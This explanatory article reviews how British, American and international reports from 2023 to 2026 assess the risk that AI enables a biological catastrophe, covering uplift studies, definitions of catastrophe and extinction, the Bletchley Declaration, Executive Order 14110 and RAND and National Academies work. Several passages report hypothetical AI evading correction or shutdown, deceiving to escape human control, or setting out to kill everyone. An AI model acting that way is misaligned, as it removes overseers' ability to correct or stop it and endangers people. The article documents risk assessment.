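# How governments and international reports assess the risk of a biological catastrophe enabled by AI

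## What is being assessed, and what "catastrophic" and "extinction" mean

Governments and the expert panels they sponsor began publishing judgements on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone cause a biological catastrophe, such as a deliberate pandemic, around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. States had worried about biological weapons long before then. Major powers ran weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and most countries have since joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons. After the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, officials paid more attention to terrorists and lone attackers, most of whom had failed because the work was too difficult for them. AI systems that can answer scientific questions at an expert's level might remove some of that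 difficulty.

The events being assessed vary greatly in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin released deliberately to cause disease, death or incapacitation. A toxin, or a germ that spreads poorly between people, harms few people beyond those directly exposed. One such attack was the Rajneeshee cult's poisoning of restaurant customers in Oregon in 1984, which made hundreds of people ill and killed nobody. A pandemic needs a pathogen that spreads from person to person across borders. Official documents often put both kinds of event under one heading, together with chemical weapons or with the whole chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) group.

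### Two ways AI could raise the risk

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The British government calls the most capable of these models at a given time "frontier AI". Such a model can explain published science to someone without training, fit the explanation to that person's circumstances and help when a procedure goes wrong. Most of the information was already on the internet, but according to Bengio and colleagues, a novice can find and understand it faster with AI than with a search engine alone.

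Developers train AI-enabled biological tools on biological data, and scientists use them to predict or design molecules, proteins or whole genomes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. These tools are most useful to people who already know what to use them for and can test the results, since many computer-generated designs fail in the laboratory.

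The usual shorthand is that general-purpose models lower the barriers and biological tools raise the ceiling. Participants used it at a Washington roundtable of more than 50 specialists in June 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the event. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study led by a former White House homeland security adviser, also lists help with biological knowledge and AI-enabled design as separate drivers of the threat, alongside cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation.

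The difference matters for severity. If more people acquire abilities that specialists already have, there will probably be more attempts, though not necessarily worse ones. A capable team with better design tools might produce something more dangerous than anything in nature. An assessment that tests only what chatbots do for novices therefore largely leaves out the most severe outcomes. The two kinds of software are also becoming harder to separate, because general-purpose agents can now operate the specialised tools for users. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or makes unskilled people capable of attacks.

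### Uplift, and the barriers that remain

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with some baseline, usually internet search. Researchers measure it by giving comparable people the same task, allowing only some of them to use AI, and comparing the results. Suppose 10 out of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 15 out of another 100 complete it with both a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points, or a more alarming-sounding 50% increase in successes. With groups of this size, chance could easily explain the whole difference. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on questions about biological threats. It found a "mild uplift" in accuracy and completeness that was not statistically significant.

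Studying how much AI helps with weapons work could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often substitute a proxy task, a harmless procedure that resembles a step in the real thing, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Someone then has to judge how well success at the proxy predicts success at the real step. The results also become outdated quickly. One participant at the Washington roundtable observed that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022.

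Knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. If a hypothetical attempt has five steps, each with an independent one-in-two chance of success, the attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI model that made one step certain would double that to about 6%, and the attempt would still usually fail. A model that helped with all five steps could make success far more likely. A large uplift on one task can therefore produce only a small uplift overall, and nobody has been able to measure the overall uplift.

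The most disputed barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn in the laboratory rather than from texts. Bengio and colleagues think AI can supply some of it, for example by giving advice over video while someone works. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. According to the Federation of American Scientists, members of the Washington roundtable warned against overconfidence in either direction, because plausible text may not translate into laboratory results and today's bottlenecks may not last.

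### Catastrophe, existential risk and extinction

Risk, in its usual technical sense, combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. Official documents are least precise in their terms for severity, but United States law defines some of them. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, and its definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines a global catastrophic risk more loosely, as the risk of something serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. It also defines a less severe category, the "catastrophic incident", as a disaster with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption, which may be confined to one country. None of these definitions includes a numerical threshold.

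Congress listed severe global pandemics and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies as separate examples of global catastrophic and existential threats. A deliberate pandemic assisted by AI falls under both. The U.S. Code also requires a report to congressional committees every ten years, with expert estimates of the likelihood and, separately, the consequences of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years.

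Philosophers use "existential risk" more broadly than Congress does. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the research institute RAND wrote for the Department of Homeland Security in response to the act, traces the broader usage to Nick Bostrom. He defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord also uses the term this way in *The Precipice*, and gives an unbreakable worldwide dictatorship as an example. The act would not count such a dictatorship as an existential risk, because people would still be alive. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, like Bostrom and Ord, goes beyond extinction and includes an irreversible end to human development.

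These definitions affect what a probability estimate means. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, cites two estimates for engineered pathogens. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged full human extinction from this cause extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. The gap is partly real disagreement and partly a difference in definition, because Ord's "existential catastrophe" also includes a collapse that survivors never reverse.

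Writers who put a number on global catastrophe choose very different ones. A common threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, uses a tenth of the world's population, which is about 80 times as many people. On most estimates, the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic was several times the lower threshold. Covid-19 comes close to it, with at least 9 million deaths according to the Federation of American Scientists. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer also kills about 10 million people a year, so the definition must be implicitly limited to new and sudden events. They add civilisation collapse to the scale, meaning a fairly rapid loss of social order, usually with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. Collapse can be the catastrophe itself, or it can lead to extinction if the survivors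 can no longer protect themselves from later threats.

Most documents about AI do not define "catastrophic" or "extinction". The glossary of Bengio and colleagues, for example, has no entry for catastrophe, existential risk or extinction. Popular usage is no more precise. People in the industry quote their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI disaster, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that by "doom" some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation.

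### How far a pandemic is from extinction

Suppose a pandemic infected 90% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, or 7.38 billion, and killed half of those infected. About 3.7 billion people would die, and about 4.5 billion would survive. That would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but more people would remain than were alive in 1970. The table compares this case with the thresholds and with some more extreme cases.

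| Outcome | Deaths | People left alive |
|---|---|---|
| Common threshold for a global catastrophe | 10 million | 8.19 billion |
| A tenth of the world's population dies | 820 million | 7.38 billion |
| Infects 90% and kills half of those infected | 3.69 billion | 4.51 billion |
| Kills 99% of everyone | 8.12 billion | 82 million |
| Kills 99.99% of everyone | 8.199 billion | 820,000 |

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, used the last of these cases in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and added that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. To reach that point, a disease would have to leave no more than about one person in 1.6 million alive.

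To cause extinction, a disease would need more than a higher death rate among the infected. It would also have to reach people on remote islands, in polar stations and in communities that isolated themselves after hearing the news. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that any survivors would have to be unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and that humanity's efforts to understand and counter the threat would have to fail. He knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause extinction. If engineered pathogens could cause it, he thinks it would more likely happen through one or more of them combined with other disasters.

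The sums count only deaths from the disease. If too few people remained at work to run food, water and power supplies, many of the 4.5 billion survivors in the middle row would also be in danger, and nobody has a good model of how many. The sums also don't address whether anyone would try to cause extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make a biological weapon, hoped to kill everybody except its own several thousand members. After doing the arithmetic, Vermeer still classed pandemics as a plausible extinction threat in a scenario where an AI system deliberately set out to kill everyone. He considered the isolated communities its main obstacle.

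An official paper may omit extinction from its biological chapter because the possibility was studied and judged unlikely, or because it was never considered. Or the paper may discuss extinction elsewhere, typically under loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it.

### What the documents are, and what they commit anyone to

The papers also differ in authority. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was negotiated, and every government that signed it had to accept each sentence, so it shows what a large and mixed group of states would say together in public. It created no legal duty, and negotiated wording tends to settle on what the most reluctant party can accept. The discussion paper that British officials wrote for the same summit could be more specific because it was not a statement of policy. The British government also published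 an intelligence-based assessment that year. Such assessments give analysts' own judgement of what is likely, which ministers may act on or ignore.

An American executive order has more force because federal agencies must follow it within the limits of the law. But any president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Congress can set up a commission, such as the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, to investigate and recommend changes, but its proposals become law only if Congress passes them.

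Independent reviews commit governments to the least. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, but the writers had full discretion over the content, made no specific policy recommendations and did not speak for the governments that supported them. Congress required the RAND assessment and a department paid for it, but the results do not necessarily reflect the department's policy. On the whole, the texts with the most political or legal weight set out the least evidence, so readers usually have to look for a government's reasons in papers that do not bind it.

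### Why the public evidence is incomplete

Governments often classify the relevant data, particularly data on other states' use of AI. Intelligence analysts can publish a conclusion without giving its source. A public statement that AI adds little for now may therefore rest on a secret experiment, published studies or general expert opinion, and outsiders often cannot tell which. The omitted material could be more alarming or more reassuring than what was published.

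Independent authors are more limited, since they may never see the secret material. Willis and colleagues used only unclassified and nonsensitive literature. An international panel with nominees from both Britain and China could hardly have pooled the two countries' intelligence. AI companies test their own models closely, but they lack governments' access to classified information about threats, and they sometimes withhold results because publication might help an attacker. Participants in the Washington roundtable proposed publishing general findings for democratic accountability and passing the sensitive details through protected channels to a small number of people.

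## The first official statements in 2023

In late October 2023, about a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published three papers on the risks of frontier AI. Its announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented them as one report in three parts. But the parts had different origins and covered different future periods, so the wording of one is not a reliable guide to the meaning of another.

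The announcement also named the summit's two main concerns: misuse by people outside governments, for example to design biological weapons, and loss of control. Official documents kept this division for the rest of the year, with biological weapons under misuse and threats to humanity's survival mostly under loss of control.

### The main discussion paper

UK government officials wrote the main part, *Frontier AI*, for discussion at the summit. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, commented on drafts, but neither they nor the government adopted its conclusions. *Frontier AI* discusses biological weapons under misuse, in a short section on "dual use" science, which can serve both peaceful and hostile ends.

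The officials said that the models of 2023 could tailor scientific explanations and laboratory instructions to a particular user, and could to some extent design experiments and work out why they had failed. But the officials called the impact of these systems on biological and chemical security "still limited", and thought that significant barriers to new laboratory work remained, though advances in AI and laboratory automation might soon lower some of them.

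There was little evidence for this reassurance, and the officials gave no source for the word "limited". They reported that experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk, and cited a forthcoming study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They also acknowledged that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this. Nobody can measure uplift without that comparison, so "limited" could equally have been too high or too low an estimate.

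The officials limited the UK government's paper to general-purpose models and explicitly excluded narrower systems such as AlphaFold, but its biological section briefly discusses AI-enabled biological tools. Scientists could already use these tools to create new proteins with simple functions. Developers often released them openly, which made safeguards difficult, and a frontier model could make the tools accessible to more people. The officials did not estimate how much worse an attack might be with such tools.

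The officials used the word "catastrophic" only for loss of control. They wrote that many experts feared people could permanently lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results, while many others thought this very unlikely. They mentioned weapons design again in that discussion, as a field in which future AI agents might surpass human experts, but did not specify the weapons. The biological section gives no death toll or probability and does not mention a pandemic. The officials never discussed how severe a biological attack could be, so these omissions do not show that they had considered an AI-assisted pandemic and judged it survivable.

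### Annex B and its scale of probability

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers only about 18 months of risks from generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images or other content. The analysts drew on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion, but did not indicate which conclusions relied on secret material. They expected digital threats such as hacking and fraud to be the most likely and the most harmful up to 2025.

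"Weapon instruction" is the last of the six significant risks listed. Violent groups and individuals could use generative AI to assemble knowledge about physical attacks, including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. AI companies' safeguards varied in effectiveness. Attackers would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, but these barriers had been falling, and AI could lower them faster.

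The analysts excluded military uses of AI. State weapons programmes have staff, laboratories and money that most terrorists lack, so the analysts probably left out some of the attackers best able to cause a catastrophe.

British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" that assigns numerical ranges to certain words. The UK government printed it at the end of Annex B. The table shows the scale alongside the forecasts most closely related to biological weapons.

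| Term | Probability | Related forecast in Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Physical supply chains will still impede the use of generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. AI will go on lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers of all kinds. |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | None |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Added risk from AI's convergence with other technologies, including biotechnology, will come after 2025. |
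| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | By 2025, AI will speed up some of the technologies with which it converges, a group that includes biotechnology. |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | None |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

In the supply-chain forecast, the analysts were at least 95% confident that an obstacle would still exist. This does not mean the chance of an attack was below 5%, because an obstacle can make attacks rarer without preventing them. The analysts used no term from the scale in the statements most directly about weapons, which said that AI had "the potential" to help terrorists develop weapons and "could" weaken the remaining barriers. They also thought it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. The supply-chain forecast ran only to 2025, so it does not apply to the models of 2026.

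### Annex A and the existential threat

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The paper carries the label "not a statement of government policy". A note defines existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. This definition is broader than the one in United States law. It is also broader than Bostrom's because the collapse need not be permanent.

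The advisers concluded in the executive summary that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". A misaligned system is one that can pursue its objective in ways its makers did not intend. Paragraph 86, in the body of the paper, has the same conclusion without the word "misused", and the advisers did not explain the difference. The word matters here because a terrorist's use of AI to start a pandemic would most naturally count as misuse.

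The rest of the chapter fits the narrower wording. According to paragraph 88, a model could pose an existential risk only if it had some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and could defeat people's countermeasures. A chatbot that advised a terrorist on biology would not need to control anything. The UK government's advisers then described three broad pathways to catastrophic or existential harm:

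- **Misalignment:** a self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- **Single point of failure:** one company gets so far ahead that its model runs many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. Misuse is one of the possible causes.
- **Overreliance:** people hand critical systems over to AI until they depend on it irreversibly and no longer fully understand it.

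None of these is a pandemic. The advisers also listed five capabilities that would make an existential risk more likely, including self-improvement and evading shutdown, but none is biological. Annex A therefore does not assess whether an engineered disease could cause extinction. It treats existential risk as a risk of losing control of AI, apart from one unexplained reference to misuse in the summary.

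The summary adds that many experts considered an existential threat "highly unlikely". On the probability yardstick at the end of Annex A, that phrase means 10–20%, which would be a large risk of extinction or collapse. But the advisers did not say which sentences used the scale, and in this one they were reporting other people's opinions. Paragraph 87 describes the same opinion as "very low likelihood", a phrase that is not on the scale. Converting the words into a percentage would therefore attribute to these experts an estimate they never made.

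Biological weapons appear in one of the advisers' five scenarios for 2030. In scenario 1, open-source developers release AI agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Intelligence services then notice terrorist groups trying to develop bioweapons using these agents, but the scenario ends before any attack. Existential risk comes up in scenario 4, where a company claims to have built an AI that can do almost any mental task and researchers worry that it could get out of control. The advisers stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. They had left out benign futures and new government policies so that officials could test their plans against difficult cases.

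### What the countries at Bletchley agreed

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The countries were Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024, but Russia is not listed.

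Nearly everything relevant to biology in the Bletchley Declaration is in one paragraph. The countries agreed that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems of control, and they were "especially concerned" about such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of these models.

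That last sentence is about frontier AI in general and does not specify a domain. The countries did not agree that AI could cause a biological catastrophe, and a government worried only about cyberattacks could have accepted the same words. Readers may still reasonably think of biological weapons, because biotechnology and deliberate harm are both mentioned close by. The declaration does not mention weapons, pandemics, existential risk or extinction. It is broader than the British discussion paper in one respect, because the countries counted some narrow AI as part of the frontier if it could cause harm, which could include AI-enabled biological tools.

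The text is good evidence that rivals such as the United States and China were willing to join in publicly naming biotechnology as an area of concern. It does not show how likely any of them thought an attack was, or whether they had studied the question or had the same event in mind. The countries cited no evidence. They agreed that the models' capabilities were "not fully understood", and at the summit they backed a scientific review led by Bengio to improve that understanding. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) likewise quotes the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, celebrating agreement "on the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants held a range of views on which risks to put first.

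Some press reports described the risk in stronger terms than the governments had. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had all agreed AI posed "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" but not "to humanity", and the added words make a very serious harm of unstated size sound close to existential.

The closed-door discussions were more specific about biology. Britain published notes of them in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023) in its role as summit chair, not as a statement of its own policy. Participants in the session on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to do harm, including by designing biological or chemical weapons. A week earlier, British officials had thought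 it unclear whether AI offered anything beyond what a web search did. The notes cite no new study that might explain the firmer view.

Participants discussed existential risk in a different session, on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo. They thought that current models posed no existential risk. They repeated Annex A's conclusion about future models almost word for word, in the version that includes misuse. In a third session, on AI in society, participants called AI an "existential threat to democracy", a phrase that does not refer to human survival.

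### The American executive order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order listed biotechnology first among AI's most pressing security risks and gave federal agencies tasks and deadlines.

The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and can be used in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The first example in the order is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.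 The others are powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. A model with any of these abilities meets the definition even if safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. Biden did not claim that any existing model met the definition.

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on such models. Companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until official testing guidance was ready, they had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This requirement did not oblige companies to run such tests.

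Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in less than 17 minutes. Biden gave no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that AI-enabled biological tools need far less computing than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them.

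A separate section of the order covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, with "a particular focus on biological weapons". Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons and to recommend how to regulate the models. The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Elsewhere, the order directed the Department of Energy to build tests for dangerous outputs, including biological ones. Agencies also had to review whether releasing federal data could help someone train AI for weapons work.

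The most practical provisions concern DNA synthesis. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. A design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical material, so suppliers who check orders and customers can stop some attempts to make dangerous material, regardless of which AI model helped. Biden told the White House science office to write a framework for these checks, including ways to identify worrying sequences and report suspicious activity. The framework only encouraged suppliers to take part, but agencies that fund life-science research had to require the researchers they funded to buy from suppliers who followed it. Privately funded buyers could still use other suppliers.

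Biden's order is strong evidence that the White House took the danger seriously, but it contains very little assessment of how great the danger was. The closest thing to a finding is a clause about the misuse of synthetic DNA and related molecules, a risk that AI "could" substantially increase. Biden gave no evidence or probability for this. The parts of the order on its purpose, principles, definitions and security measures never mention catastrophe or extinction. Biden mostly told other people to find out how large the risk was. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, asked what framework experts would use to evaluate biological risk with and without AI tools, since existing research rules did not adequately define a worrying level of risk. British officials had run into much the same problem when they found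 no studies that compared AI with web search.

### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border and climate policy. He mentioned AI only in the title of the revoked order and made no finding about biological risk, so the revocation is not evidence that the new administration had studied the danger and judged it small.

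Biden's instructions lapsed that day, including those to collect companies' reports, with a lower threshold for biological models, and to tie research funding to DNA screening. Homeland Security's duty to test the screening and report on it every year lapsed too. Actions that agencies had already taken under the order did not lapse automatically. Trump told two senior policy advisers to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Studies that agencies had already finished remained available. Some of the tasks in a later order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, resemble Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

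## United States assessments from 2024 to 2026

Biden's executive order on AI led to two studies of AI and biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security finished one in April 2024, and the National Academies published the other in March 2025, about two months after Trump revoked the order. The Homeland Security study covered AI in general and all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while the National Academies study covered only AI-enabled biological tools, and mainly whether someone could use them to design a contagious disease.

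### The Homeland Security report

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 24-page report for the president, and the department made it public on 21 June 2024. The Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside model testers contributed, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

The officials thought AI could, over time, affect "the means, accessibility, or likelihood" of a successful CBRN attack. Publicly available tools could make it easier for attackers to learn about the composition, development and delivery of chemical and biological weapons. Attackers would still need a laboratory, but the officials worried that remotely operated "cloud labs" might make that less of an obstacle, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

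Axios' *DHS* (2024) noted that some chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates, invented results or relied on doubtful data. The officials expected accuracy to improve, so these failures were reassuring only about the models of 2024. They also thought AI could help defenders, for example by tracing an attack to its source.

Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) called the report a "stark warning" about "catastrophic weapons". The sentence Bloomberg quoted from the report is more cautious: widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". The passages journalists quoted contain no probability or death toll.

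The officials made many nonbinding recommendations, including criteria for keeping sensitive biological data out of public databases that AI could train on, guidance on releasing models' code and weights, and standard tests with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers. They also noted that the country had no overarching legal framework for AI research. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that AI companies wanted to do a good job on high-risk threats but were "not quite sure exactly how" (*DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*).

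### How the National Academies isolated what AI adds

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies committee of experts used the symbol ∆AI, or "delta AI", for the uplift that comes specifically from AI-enabled biological tools. The National Academies are private, non-profit institutions, and the Defense Department sponsored the study.

The committee divided biological engineering into a repeating cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. AI helps most with design and can also help people learn from experimental data, but it does much less for building and testing. A tool that narrows 10,000 candidate designs to 100 saves a lot of work, but someone still has to make those 100 and test whether any of them function.

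The committee then applied this analysis to three harmful tasks, from the simplest to the most complex.

| Design task | What the tools could do, in the committee's judgement | Possible scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Toxins and other single molecules | Design new ones and redesign known ones | Probably local |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Perhaps model a few specific features, with limited accuracy | Epidemic or pandemic |
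| Designing a virus from scratch | No available tool could do it | Epidemic or pandemic |

The committee warned that some redesigned toxins might escape the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Designing a virus from scratch would be the most serious of the three advances, partly because defenders would start with no information about the virus.

### Why the committee thought a designed pandemic was out of reach

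The main reason was a lack of data. AlphaFold's developers could train it on about 200,000 protein structures, which individual laboratories had determined over decades. Scientists can also measure a protein's structure directly, but a virus's ability to spread or cause severe disease depends on many interacting parts of the virus and its host, and on evolution. Scientists have deposited more than 15 million genome sequences of the Covid-19 virus in one database but have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on sequences alone has little information about how the differences between them affect the virus.

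The National Academies used gene therapy to illustrate the limits of designing viruses with AI. Gene therapists use viruses that cannot replicate to carry treatments into cells, and they have unusually good data on which cells these viruses enter. Even so, researchers who want to redirect one of these viruses to different cells have to generate many candidates with AI and narrow them down through repeated rounds of laboratory work. If AI cannot yet produce a good design on the first try for a well-studied virus that doesn't replicate, designing a new pandemic virus should be much harder.

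Laboratory work was the other obstacle. The committee wrote that anyone making a biological weapon would have to validate it experimentally, which takes considerable resources. Better biological models would not remove this bottleneck, though improved automated laboratories might. The committee concluded that AI-enabled biological tools could not currently be used to design from scratch and then build a transmissible agent with epidemic or pandemic potential.

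The committee reached this conclusion without assessing general-purpose chatbots, although it did consider how they might later help people operate specialised tools. It saw no classified information, and the National Academies described the work as "not intended to be a threat assessment". The committee also pointed out that many dangerous pathogens already exist and that attackers could use them without further engineering. A novice who used a chatbot to work with a known pathogen would therefore fall almost entirely outside the study.

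The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, would watch for particular datasets and abilities and reassess the risk when one appeared. One proposed trigger was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. Later in 2025, scientists used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which comes close to that trigger but is still far from designing one that could cause a human pandemic.

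The committee identified scarce data as a main barrier to harmful design, but the government has good reasons to remove that barrier. The committee itself urged federal agencies to create large, high-quality biological datasets and make them publicly available, because researchers need the same kind of data for vaccines and treatments. It suggested weighing these benefits against the risks.

### The biotechnology commission and competition with China

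Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology as an independent body in the legislative branch. Senator Todd Young chaired it. The commission's statutory purpose was to review advances in emerging biotechnology and associated technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Misuse of AI was at most a small part of that review.

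For *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology held more than 1,800 consultations, visited sites across the country and reviewed both unclassified and classified material, including secrets that the National Academies' committee did not see. The commission focused mostly on competition with China rather than the risk of a biological catastrophe enabled by AI. It warned that China was quickly becoming dominant in biotechnology and that the United States had about three years to respond. It mainly recommended that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years to attract more private investment to the industry.

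The executive summary briefly discusses biological weapons. The commissioners wrote that AI, engineering and automation were turning biology into a field of design, which could, "in the wrong hands", help people develop powerful weapons. They also asked how global security would change if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them against the United States. They did not answer the question there, and they gave no probability or estimate of deaths. They were mainly concerned about a hostile state, whereas Homeland Security had worried about AI making weapons accessible to more people.

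The section on protecting against the harms of biotechnology takes up six of about 146 pages before the appendices, or roughly 4%. Its main recommendation, 4.4a, is that Congress direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology research and innovation. Under one of its four principles, the commission also calls for international standards against deliberate or accidental misuse, developed with China "where prudent".

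The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had dealt with AI more directly in its *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), which includes separate short papers on the risks of combining AI with biology and on policy options. The small space given to the subject in the 2025 report therefore reflects the commission's priorities rather than a finding that the danger is small.

### RAND's assessment for the government

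None of these bodies asked whether an AI-assisted pandemic could kill everyone. Two RAND studies came closer to addressing that question, but only the 2024 study was commissioned by a government.

Willis and colleagues wrote a review for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency of what was known about six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Where they could, they estimated the likelihood and potential harm of each. They also described what caused each risk and whether it would change over the next decade.

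The assessment's summary of the worst consequences listed human extinction as a possible result of a large asteroid impact and of the ecological damage from a nuclear war. For pandemics, it listed death, illness and massive economic and social disruption, but not extinction. For AI, it listed the worsening of other catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and possible "human disempowerment".

Willis and colleagues did not present this difference as proof that humanity would survive any pandemic. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics would become more frequent, but little evidence for assessing pandemics that begin with a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen. The government had asked directly about catastrophe and extinction, but the researchers called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and had too little evidence on the combination of AI and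 engineered disease to estimate its probability.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND published the other study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer proposed it himself and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. He wrote in Scientific American that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, and left aside whether one would try.

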